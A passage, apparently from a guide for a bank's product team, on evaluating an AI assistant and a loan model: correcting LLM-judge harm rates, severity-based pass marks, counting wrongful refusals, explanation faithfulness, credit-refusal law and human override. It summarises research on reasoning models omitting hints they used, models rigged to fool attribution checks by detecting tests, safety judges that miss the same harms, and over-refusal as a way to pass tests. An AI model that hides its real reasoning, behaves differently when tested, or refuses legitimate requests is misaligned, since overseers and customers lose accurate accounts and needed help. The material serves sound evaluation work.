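Suppose the judge flags 3 percent of Feature A's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. The true rate of harmful answers is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3 percent. In 10,000 answers, about 128 are harmful. The judge flags 103 of them and misses 25, and it also flags 197 harmless answers. About two-thirds of its flags are false alarms, and a team that reported 3 percent would report more than twice the true rate.

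Results like this depend on accurate error rates, and published ones vary widely. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a judge caught 79 of the 83 responses that a person had labelled unsafe and wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe ones. In *SARSteer* (2025), a judge caught 183 of 186 unsafe responses but also flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. All 43 were clear refusals followed by harmless related information, such as advice on prevention. *ExpGuard* (2026) includes a test of safety classifiers, small models trained only to label content, on financial answers. With false alarms held to 1 percent, they caught between 31 and 78 percent of the harmful ones. The bank's 3 percent means something different with each set of error rates:

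| Source of the error rates | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 2% | 1.3% |
| *ExpGuard*, best result | 78% | 1% | 2.6% |
| *ExpGuard*, worst result | 31% | 1% | 6.7% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | 95% | 4.5% | Below zero |
| *SARSteer* | 98% | 14% | Below zero |

A rate below zero is impossible. The result is negative because a judge that wrongly flags 4.5 percent of harmless answers should flag more than 3 percent of answers even if none are harmful, so those error rates can't describe the bank's conversations. They may not even stay the same within one study. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, the same judge's false alarm rate rose from 4.5 to 16.5 percent when the agents used stored memories to answer.

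The bank therefore has to measure the judge's accuracy on a sample of its own conversations labelled by people. For rare harms, the judge's specificity matters most. In the worked example, the corrected rate would be zero if specificity were 0.97 and 2.5 percent if it were 0.99. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this labelling. By its variance formula, if the judge marks 10,000 answers and people have labelled 100 harmful and 200 harmless examples, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3.8 percent. With 5,000 harmless examples, the range narrows to roughly 0.6 to 1.9 percent. It is often cheaper to have people read all 300 flagged answers, which removes the false alarms, and then a random sample of the rest to look for misses.

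The correction fails when the judge flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automated release check flagged none of 100 test conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. When the flagged rate is zero, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the true rate. The judge had detected many of the problems. In a run of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, but the developers had set the release check to respond only to crashes and a few fixed rules. The bank can find a fault like this by planting some known harmful answers and checking that they stop the release.

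A judge that misses harm also weakens a clean result. With a sensitivity of 0.80, the bound from 600 unflagged tests is 3 / (0.80 × 600), or about 0.6 percent. With a sensitivity of 0.31, it is 1.6 percent. These bounds assume that the judge is equally likely to miss any harmful answer. If it always misses one kind, the test gives no bound for that kind.

Adding a second judge helps less than one might hope, because judges often miss the same harmful responses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports that a commercial judge confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses. A separate open classifier missed 15 of those 30, when about three would be expected by chance. Other judges, including leading models, then assessed ten confident misses that people had labelled harmful, and none of these judges caught more than one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges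 did little better than chance on responses from hostile tests, and sometimes agreed almost unanimously on wrong answers. Its sample was unusually hard because it contained only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judge models and found them fairly consistent on violence but not on advice in regulated fields, such as finance. One judge labelled most such advice unsafe on the ground that an AI shouldn't give it at all, while others passed it. The comparison measured consistency, not accuracy, so it doesn't show which judge was right. A bank that wants a useful label has to define harmful financial advice in its instructions to the judge.

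### Setting the pass mark by severity

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority should set an acceptable failure rate before anyone tests the system, as happens in aviation. It argues that engineers can't derive this rate, because it is a judgement about how much harm people will accept. No authority has set a rate for bank chatbots, so the bank has to choose its own and write down why.

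They also suggest a risk budget, which divides the acceptable total among the ways a system can fail and weights each by how often people encounter it. This can save the bank a great deal of testing. Suppose it will accept 60 wrong overdraft fees a month. Among all 200,000 conversations that is 3 in 10,000, which would take 10,000 clean tests. But only 6,000 customers a month ask about the fee, so the bank can test fee questions alone, accept a rate of 1 in 100, and stop after 300. The same method gives a pass mark for other rows of the harm table:

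| Harm | People exposed each month | Most the bank will accept | Highest rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong overdraft fee | 6,000 | 60 a month | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Promise of a payment holiday the bank doesn't offer | 900 | 3 a month | 1 in 300 | 900 |
| Fraud report fobbed off | 400 | 1 a year | 1 in 4,800 | 14,400 |
| Joint account holder's new address revealed | 40 | None | None | No number is enough |

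In the third row, even a perfect result on a test of 100 urgent reports leaves a bound of 3 percent, or up to 12 customers a month who may not get help while someone empties their account. The bank is unlikely to write 14,400 realistic and independent fraud reports. It would do better to change the design, as with the address, and permanently display the phone number for freezing an account beside the chat window, where the model can't omit it.

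Kaur accounts for severity more formally, using the cost of a mistake. Suppose that releasing a harmful assistant would cost the bank 100 times as much as delaying a good one, and that the bank initially considers the two equally likely. The tests then have to bring the odds that the assistant is harmful down to 1:100. This takes 915 clean tests if the harm rate is 1 percent for a harmful assistant and 0.5 percent for a good one, and 9,204 if the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent.

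Levy and Perl calculate their upper bound with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that works for any score between 0 and 1. It is safe but very conservative when a test has only passes and failures and finds no failures. For 600 clean tests it gives a bound of 5 percent, ten times the bound from the rule of three, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 would take about 150 million clean tests. The bank can use the rule of three, which is tighter. Levy and Perl exclude hostile users, as the bank's table does. They illustrate the framework with a car's emergency braking system but do not certify a real one.

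Demanding zero failures can also block a good feature. If the assistant's true error rate on fee questions is only 1 in 1,000, it has a 26 percent chance of failing a 300-question test that allows no failures. Allowing two failures in 630 questions supports the same bound of 1 in 100, and the same assistant would fail that test only about 3 percent of the time. The team must choose between these rules before the test. It also can't rerun a failed test until it passes, because an assistant with a true error rate of 1 in 100 will pass the 300-question test about one time in twenty, and so has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. After a fix, the team needs fresh questions, because it may have fixed only the errors it saw.

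### Counting wrongful refusals

The easiest way to pass all these tests is to refuse more, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that several recent safety benchmarks still treat refusal as the only desired response.

Suppose a stricter filter cuts Feature A's harmful answers from 0.5 to 0.1 percent of conversations but raises wrongful refusals from 1 to 4 percent. Each month, the bank prevents 800 harmful answers and turns away 6,000 more customers with legitimate questions. If the harmful answers only misstated fees slightly, and some of the refused customers were reporting stolen cards, the filter has made things worse.

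The bank should therefore report both rates for every version it tests. Wrongful refusals are usually common enough to estimate directly. The team samples 1,000 legitimate messages at random, and people label each reply as an answer, a transfer to someone who can help, or a refusal. If 20 are refusals, the rate is 2 percent, with a 95 percent range of about 1.2 to 3.1 percent. The pass mark should again depend on severity. The bank might tolerate 2 percent on general questions, but a refusal to help with a lost card belongs in the same severity group as the fraud reports in the table above.

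The people labelling replies need a clear rule for partial help. An assistant that refuses to move money for a caller it can't identify, but explains how to freeze the account, has responded correctly. The replies that the judge in *SARSteer* wrongly flagged as harmful were similar, so a team that trusted such a judge might train the assistant to stop giving some of its best answers.

### Are the numbers too precise?

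A sceptic could accept the arithmetic and still object to using the result. The 0.5 percent figure depends on assumptions about independence, the choice of messages and the judge, and the bank can't fully verify any of them, even though the figure looks like a measurement. Customers will change how they write once the assistant is live, and the supplier may change the model. Managers will remember the number without the assumptions behind it. On this view, it would be more honest for the bank to describe what it tested in words and leave out the percentage.

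The objection is right that 600 clean tests don't justify a forecast to the board that Feature A will give at most 1,000 harmful answers a month. But if the board hears only "We found no harmful outputs", it may assume the rate is zero, which is even less justified.

The bound is also more reliable for rejecting claims than for supporting them. Near-duplicate messages, missed harm and untested kinds of conversation all mean that the bank knows less than the formula implies. Even without these problems, 600 clean tests would not show a rate below 1 in 10,000, so the bank can reject any claim that they do. Hostile prompts can have the opposite effect and make ordinary use look worse than it is, which is another reason to keep the two kinds of test separate.

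The bank can make the number less falsely precise by recording the test conditions next to it. For Feature A, the entry might read: "We found no harmful answers in 600 conversations, which we drew at random from September's customer emails and ran once each on the release version. Two people read every reply. The upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 0.5 percent for messages of this kind. The test did not cover hostile users." A staged release to a small share of customers can tighten the bound later, using real messages.

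## Whether users can understand a decision

Product teams use the word "explainability" for at least four different things. A team that asks only "Is the feature explainable?" can honestly answer yes and still leave a declined loan applicant with nothing she can use. For Feature B, the four are:

| What the bank provides | Example | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI is involved | "A computer model assessed your application before a member of staff decided" | The customer |
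| A general description of the system | Its inputs, the past loans it learned from, its error rates, and how staff use the result | The auditor, and staff in training |
| The reasons for one decision | "Your debt and your short credit history lowered your score" | The reviewing employee and the customer |
| What would change the outcome | "With €4,000 less debt you would have been approved" | The customer |

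The customer wants to know whether the bank has a fact wrong and whether it is worth applying again. The employee who reviews the file needs to see the reasons before making a decision, in enough detail to notice, for example, a debt that the customer has already repaid. An auditor mainly wants to know whether the bank can reproduce any explanation it has sent, using the stored inputs and the right version of the model. The checklist needs a separate item for each of these three people.

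For the last two rows, it also matters whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it names what actually drove the output. If the model turned the applicant down mainly because of her postcode, the sentence about debt and credit history is unfaithful, however reasonable it sounds.

### A model simple enough to read

The surest way to get faithful reasons is to use a model that people can read. Lenders have long used scorecards, which award points for each input and approve anyone who reaches the pass mark. Suppose Feature B were a scorecard with three inputs and a pass mark of 75, and one applicant scored 65:

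| Input | Her points | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants who only just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 32 | 24 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 25 | 23 |
| Income | 30 | 31 | 28 |
| Total | 65 | 88 | 75 |

Anyone at the bank can check the sum, but the main reason for the refusal still depends on which applicants she is compared with. Compared with all applicants, she lost most on debt (12 points, against 10 on credit history). Compared with those who only just passed, she lost most on credit history (8 points, against 4 on debt). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the US rules for refusal letters, allows either method. The bank should choose one comparison in advance and keep to it, because otherwise staff could pick the less embarrassing reason in each case.

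### Dividing a score among its inputs

A complex model doesn't list points for each input as a simple scorecard does, so data scientists use feature-attribution scores, which divide one output among the inputs. The best known are Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players.

Suppose the bank replaces the scorecard with a model that estimates the chance that an applicant will repay in full, and recommends approval at 80 percent or more. The same applicant gets 70 percent. To keep the example small, only her debt and credit history differ from typical values. The bank runs the model four times:

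| Values taken from the applicant | Estimated chance of repaying |
|---|---|
| Neither | 86% |
| Her debt only | 80% |
| Her credit history only | 82% |
| Both | 70% |

Separately, her debt takes 6 points off her score and her credit history takes off 4, but together they take off 16, because this model subtracts more for debt when the history is short. Shapley's method divides the extra 6 points by adding the inputs in every possible order and averaging each input's effect. If debt is added first, it lowers the score by 6 points and history then lowers it by 10. If history is added first, it lowers the score by 4 and debt then lowers it by 12. The averages are 9 points for debt and 7 for history, which add up to 16.

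For n inputs, the value for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the model's estimate when it gets the applicant's own values for S and typical values for the rest. With 20 inputs there are about a million sets, so software usually takes a sample or exploits the structure of the model.

In the table, cutting her debt to a typical level gains her 12 points, from 70 to 82 percent, but people can easily mistake the 9 points for debt for that gain. The result also depends on which values are chosen as typical, as it did with the scorecard. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, reports repeated findings that practitioners misinterpret or mistrust such analyses.

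A model's builder can also manipulate the scores. Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that discriminated on real data while two popular attribution methods attributed their decisions to harmless inputs. Those methods test a model on artificial cases, which the rigged models detected and made unbiased decisions on. A bank that buys a loan model should therefore also compare outcomes between groups.

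### What would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. On the scorecard, the applicant needs 10 more points. If each €1,000 of debt lowers the score by 2.5 points, she would pass with €4,000 less debt. If each year of credit history adds 2 points, she would also pass with five more years of history, but only the debt is something she can act on this year. Her credit history was the main reason for the refusal by the second comparison in the scorecard table, so the most useful change may not address the main reason.

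For a complex model, software searches for small changes to the inputs that would change the decision. It can easily find useless ones, such as being four years younger, so the bank has to list the inputs a person can change. The bank also has to consider what else would change. If the applicant repays €4,000 out of her savings and the model counts savings, she may be declined again. If the bank retrains the model in the meantime, the letter may no longer be correct, so it should give a date and not promise approval.

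The bank can test these letters by taking 200 declined applications, making the change that each letter names, adjusting savings and anything else that would change with it, and running Feature B again. The letters pass if Feature B recommends approving all 200. By the rule of three, the bank can then be about 95 percent confident that at most 1.5 percent of such letters are false.

### Citations and stated reasons in Feature A

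Nobody can see how a large language model reached an answer the way they can with a scorecard. Feature A can instead link to the help page an answer is based on and give a written account of how it reached the answer.

A link lets the customer check the answer, but the linked page may not support it, as in the Air Canada and Google cases, so the bank has to test for that. The bank can also test whether the answer came from the page. An engineer changes the overdraft fee from €12 to €14 in a test copy of the help pages and asks the assistant about the fee again. If the assistant still gives €12 and links to the page, the link doesn't show where the answer came from.

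The written explanation is harder to check. Many language models write out a chain of thought, a passage of intermediate reasoning, before they answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 definition, under which an explanation is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". An explanation is unfaithful if it includes something that played no part in that process or omits something that did.

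Researchers usually test for omissions in a model's reasoning by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a line suggesting one of the answers. If the model switches to the suggested answer, its reasoning ought to mention the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. The rate was below 20 percent for many kinds of hint, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives that figure for the study.

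Chua and Evans (2025) got a higher figure, 59 percent, for the same DeepSeek model, and 7 percent for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason. So reasoning models seem to be more faithful than their predecessors, but *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that this comparison used only one type of hint, in which someone suggests an answer, and one set of exam questions. All of these models are well over a year old, so the bank can infer little from the exact percentages about the model it will buy.

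Other tests interfere with the model's reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several, in which testers ask for the answer without any reasoning, insert a mistake into the reasoning, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning to reach it.

These tests help explain why findings differ so much. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to solve the problem. It also cites work from 2026 in which models kept producing reasoning long after settling on an answer. Most of Feature A's questions are easy. A model doesn't need several steps to look up a fee, so its explanations of such answers deserve the least trust.

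The bank can run a similar test on refunds. *Position* (2026) describes measuring faithfulness by changing the factors named as decisive in the reasoning. Suppose the assistant refuses a refund "because the payment is more than 60 days old". A tester changes the payment date to 30 days ago and runs the conversation again. If the assistant still refuses, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. The tester then restores the date and changes something the assistant did not mention, such as the customer's language. If the refund now goes through, the explanation left out a factor that affected the decision.

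Making the decision in code instead of leaving it to the model would be better still. The refund limit already belongs in the refund tool's code, and the 60-day rule can go there too. The tool can then return the rule that blocked the payment, and the assistant only has to pass it on to the user.

### Testing whether people understand

A faithful explanation can still go over people's heads. The usual check is to ask users whether they found it clear, which measures how they feel about it. The bank can measure understanding with three tasks:

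- Predict the output. A reviewer sees a new application and says what Feature B will recommend.
- Name a change. She says which change to the application would reverse the recommendation.
- Find the errors. She reviews a set of recommendations, some of them wrong, and says which she would reject.

For the employee who reviews loans, the most important test of an explanation is whether it helps them make good decisions, and good results on other tests don't guarantee that. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca et al., 2020) found that how well people predicted an AI's output did not indicate how well they made decisions with its help. Neither did their trust in the AI or their preferences among explanations.

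Suppose that, without an explanation, the bank's reviewers accept 90 percent of right recommendations and 60 percent of wrong ones. With an explanation, they accept 95 percent and 75 percent. Reviewers now trust the recommendations more, but they are worse at telling right ones from wrong ones, because the gap between the two acceptance rates has narrowed from 30 points to 20.

A summary figure could hide this. If 90 percent of Feature B's 5,000 monthly recommendations are right, the explanation leads reviewers to accept 225 more right ones and 75 more wrong ones. The share of correct final decisions rises from 85 to 88 percent, and the team may announce that the explanation works, even though reviewers would have reached 90 percent by accepting every recommendation. The share rises because reviewers defer more often to a model that is usually right. If the model were right less than 75 percent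 of the time, the same change in behaviour would make decisions worse. The bank employs reviewers to catch wrong recommendations, and they now miss 375 a month, up from 300.

In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well reviewers tell correct decisions from incorrect ones, separately from their general willingness to agree. Here d′ falls only slightly, from 1.03 to 0.97, so the explanation has mostly made reviewers more willing to agree and has hardly changed their ability to judge.

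To detect a rise in the acceptance of wrong recommendations from 60 to 75 percent, the bank needs about 150 independent judgements of such recommendations with the explanation and 150 without. Thirty reviewers in each group could each judge 40 files, 10 of them with a wrong recommendation, which gives 300 relevant judgements per group. But judgements by the same person are correlated. If the correlation is 0.1, the correction for near-duplicate prompts reduces the 300 to about 158, which is just enough. Reviewers who see so many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work, so the test probably overstates how well they catch errors.

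A team could save money by giving the tasks to language models instead of people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tries this on an earlier experiment, but in one of the two tasks the models were already so accurate without advice that advice and explanations could do little to improve their accuracy.

The test for customers should be shorter. The bank can show 50 customers a refusal letter and ask what the main reason was, what would change the result, and what to do if the debt figure is wrong. If 45 answer all three correctly, the share of all customers who would do so is probably between 78 and 97 percent.

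### What experiments have found

In the 2021 paper *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its estimate, and the model used either two inputs or eight. Those who saw a formula with two inputs were the best at predicting what the model would estimate, but they did not follow its estimates more closely. People who saw the formula were also worse at noticing large mistakes, such as a bad estimate for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, probably because they had too much to look at.

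In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People judged whether reviews were positive and answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The advice made their answers more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve accuracy further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

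A meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people did better with AI advice and explanations than alone, but no better than with the advice by itself. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and that explanations made no significant difference.

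These are averages over very different explanations, and some kinds do help. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* recounts an experiment by Valerie Chen and colleagues in which people predicted income from census records and occupation from short biographies. Showing them similar past cases improved their accuracy. Highlighting the inputs that mattered most did not, and on the census records, people shown the highlights were less accurate than the control group. The census task is closer to Feature B, since both involve a table of facts about a person. So the bank might show its reviewers the two most similar past borrowers and whether they repaid. This comparison would leave out applicants the bank turned down, because it has no repayment records for them.

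*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) offers a plausible reason for the mixed results. In five studies with 731 people, an AI suggested the way out of a maze. Explanations reduced the acceptance of wrong advice when they made the answer to a hard maze quick to check. When checking the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze, people tended not to check it. A reviewer can compare a similar past case with the current one fairly quickly, but a bar chart of 20 attribution scores gives them nothing to check the decision against.

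*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the newest of these papers, reports three controlled studies with visual puzzles and law school logic questions. In the visual puzzles, the AI's answer accounted for most of the gain, and the formats for presenting extra information did not differ significantly. Showing the AI's estimated probabilities, a simpler option, gave slightly better accuracy and recovery from the AI's errors, though the difference could be due to chance. None of these experiments tested loan officers working through a queue of files, so the bank has good reason to run its own. It could compare the recommendation alone, with a probability, and with two similar cases.

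### What the law requires

In the leading European case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22) that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. The customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how (summarised in the court's *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

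Simply handing over the algorithm does not meet this test. The Court suggested that a company could tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation), but did not require this in every case. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. The bank therefore can't rely on a supplier's confidentiality clause to refuse an explanation.

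The ruling interprets the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which grants this right for automated decisions. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the same court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An employee reviews every recommendation Feature B makes, but if reviewers accept nearly all of them, the bank shouldn't count on that review to exempt the feature.

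Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for a deployer to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limits. If a deployer's decision is based on a listed high-risk system and seriously harms a person's interests, Article 86 gives that person the right to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if the decision was not fully automated.

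Article 13 is one of the postponed high-risk duties, so it binds the bank from 2 December 2027. Under the amended *Article 113*, the postponement covers three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in another chapter. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that duties the amendments do not address keep their old dates. On that reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules defining which systems are high-risk are in the postponed sections, so it isn't clear whether a declined applicant can use the Article 86 right yet. The bank will need the same explanation for the GDPR anyway, so it has little to gain by waiting.

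US law is older and more specific about what a refusal letter must say. A lender that refuses credit must give its principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The CFPB's commentary says that the reasons must match the factors "actually considered or scored" and that more than four are unlikely to help. If the score caused the refusal, the reasons must come from the score. If an employee refused an applicant who had passed the scoring, they must come from the employee's review. A lender must disclose a principal factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes the rule that telling applicants they "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is insufficient.

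A US lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against an applicant, so a rejection letter can just give "length of residence" as a reason. The same letter might well fail in Europe, where the customer must be able to understand how the company used her data. A bank that lends in both places should write the letter to the European standard and check it against the American one.

The US rule still stands, although the CFPB has withdrawn some guidance on it. The agency's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists two circulars on refusal letters, one about complex algorithms, that it withdrew on 12 May 2025. The National Consumer Law Center notes in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the agency did not dispute the content of what it withdrew. In *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, trade columnist Liput (2026) reports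 a new circular on complex algorithms from May 2026, but lenders must give accurate reasons with or without it.

Colorado goes further from 1 January 2027. Banks there will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to deny them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). Seeing and correcting that data may help a declined applicant with a wrong debt figure on file more than any list of reasons would.

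### Should Feature B use only a readable model?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that lenders, courts and hospitals should use models people can read. She reasoned that an explanation added to a complex model can't always match it, because an explanation that did could replace the model. Some customers will therefore get wrong reasons for the decisions about them. She also disputed that readable models are less accurate than complex ones when the data are meaningful facts in a table. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a complex loan model and explain it. Her team instead submitted a readable model that was about as accurate.

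One objection to readable models is that they can be less accurate on some datasets, which harms applicants. If a complex model would wrongly decline 80 good borrowers a month and a scorecard would wrongly decline 100, using the scorecard denies loans to 20 more good borrowers a month. Another objection is that a readable model can be too long to check. A scorecard with 60 inputs shows exactly how a decision was made, but no reviewer will work through it 40 times a day. In the apartment experiment, people who could see the model's formula were also worse at catching its errors.

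Rudin's argument about faithfulness still holds after both replies. With a scorecard, the bank can send a declined applicant the true reasons without needing an attribution method, a choice of typical values, or someone who understands both. But she can't assume that reviewers will catch more mistakes with a scorecard. If they caught 30 of the scorecard's 100 wrongful refusals but only 5 of the complex model's 80, the scorecard would leave 70 people wrongly declined and the complex model 75. If they caught 5 of each, the totals would be 95 and 75.

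Before release, the bank can measure the models' errors on old files and use the reviewer test to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Readable models tend to do well on data like loan records, so it makes sense to start with the scorecard and require the team proposing anything more complex to show how many wrongful refusals it would prevent.

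## Whether a person can override the system

An override is a person's power to reject, change, stop or undo what a system does. The product team needs to know which form of override a feature has and what happens when somebody uses it. Ticking "Can a person overrule the system?" is of little use without those details, because nearly every AI feature has an override in theory. The team could tick it for Feature B, for example, just because a member of staff reviews everything the feature recommends.

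| Form of override | Example at the bank | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an action before it happens | A supervisor confirms each large refund | She may approve without reading |
| Rejecting or changing a recommendation | A reviewer grants a loan that Feature B would decline | She has to know which recommendations are wrong |
| Stopping a running process | The night shift blocks all further refunds | The refunds already paid are still gone |
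| Undoing a completed action | The bank reverses a refund or reopens a declined application | Nobody can take back a disclosed address |
| Appeal by the person affected | A declined applicant asks for a second look at her file | Many people never appeal |

Company policies often describe oversight by the person's role in the process. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual scheme: a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. A manager who reads the monthly refund totals is over the loop. Feature B's reviewers are in the loop, but that doesn't guarantee they can change anything.

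### Four conditions for a usable override

A person can use an override only if she has the authority, information and time to do so, and faces no negative consequences for using it. The bank can check each of these conditions before release.

| Condition | Question | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can the most junior reviewer on shift reverse a recommendation without asking anyone? | She reverses one on a dummy file, and the dummy letter changes |
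| Information | Does her screen show the documents behind the recommendation, or only the score? | Using only that screen, she can find the wrong figure in each of ten test files |
| Time | How many seconds pass between the decision to stop refunds and the last refund? | Under 60, at three in the morning |
| No penalty | Does rejecting a recommendation take more work than accepting it, or count against a target? | The same number of steps, and no target that an override would hurt |

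Feature A handles between four and five conversations a minute on average. If stopping it takes 60 seconds, about five more customers reach the refund tool. That number rises to about 550 if the night shift has to wake an engineer and stopping it takes two hours.

Reviewers also need enough time for each case. Someone who handles 40 loan files in a seven-hour day has about ten minutes for each, including those with a missing payslip. Ben Green, an algorithmic fairness researcher quoted in *Green* (Hindi, 2025), says that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

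Even a little extra effort can discourage people from overriding a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that they believed an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort. Many companies add this effort by asking reviewers to justify a rejection in writing but letting them accept with one click. The bank could ask for a one-line reason for every acceptance and rejection, or for a random sample of both.

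### Rite Aid's alerts

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, had employees judge whether face recognition matches were correct, and they still accused innocent customers. From 2012 to 2020 it used the software in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting and other offences. When the software matched a customer to a watchlist photo, employees got a phone alert with both pictures and an instruction, usually to approach the person and ask them to leave. The company told employees to follow the instruction if they believed the match was correct.

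The FTC (2023), the US consumer protection regulator, alleged in its complaint that employees had little basis for that judgement. The alerts generally left out the software's confidence score, and Rite Aid never trained staff to compare faces. As of July 2020, most watchlist entries had no complete name, so staff couldn't check a customer's identity against them.

Rite Aid eventually switched to software that let employees reject an alert by marking it a "Bad Match", and company policy required them to record an outcome for every alert. Between December 2019 and July 2020, they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts. Recording a rejection didn't necessarily help either. One photo from a store in the Bronx produced more than 1,000 alerts in 2020, over 99 percent of them in or near Los Angeles. Every outcome that staff recorded for it was "Bad Match", but Rite Aid kept the photo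 on the list.

Discretion also made some outcomes worse. When an alert told employees only to observe a customer or offer service, they recorded asking the customer to leave more often than observing. In one incident, an alert matched a Black woman to a watchlist photo of someone employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked the woman to leave before they realised the alert was false.

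Rite Aid settled, so no court tested these allegations. The settlement bans the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, according to the FTC's announcement. If it uses any similar biometric system later, it must notify the people it acts against and answer their complaints in writing. According to the FTC's guidance to businesses, it must also shut the system down if it has reason to believe that inaccuracies contribute to a risk of harm. These terms add a way to stop the system and a way to appeal its results, and neither depends on a store employee comparing two photos.

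Based on the Bronx photo, the bank's checklist could also cover who finds out when reviewers have rejected the same kind of recommendation ten times, and what that person has to do about it.

### What has to go right

Human review works as a safeguard only if a reviewer is present when the system makes an error, notices it, is willing to act, and acts correctly. Even small weaknesses at each of these steps compound. Suppose a reviewer opens 95 percent of the wrong files in time, notices the error in half of those, acts on 90 percent of the errors she notices, and gets 90 percent of those right. She corrects 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 of the errors, or about 38 percent.

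In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the policies assume people can do this job when the evidence suggests they can't. Agencies then adopt faulty algorithms with a false sense of security, and blame for mistakes shifts from the people who chose the algorithm to its operators.

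The easiest premise to satisfy, at least formally, is that a person is present. A person opens every loan file, though nobody watches Feature A pay refunds at night. But someone can be responsible for a system without attending to it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed twelve regular AI users, one of whom reported scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's 1983 point about industrial automation to AI agents: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared she is to intervene.

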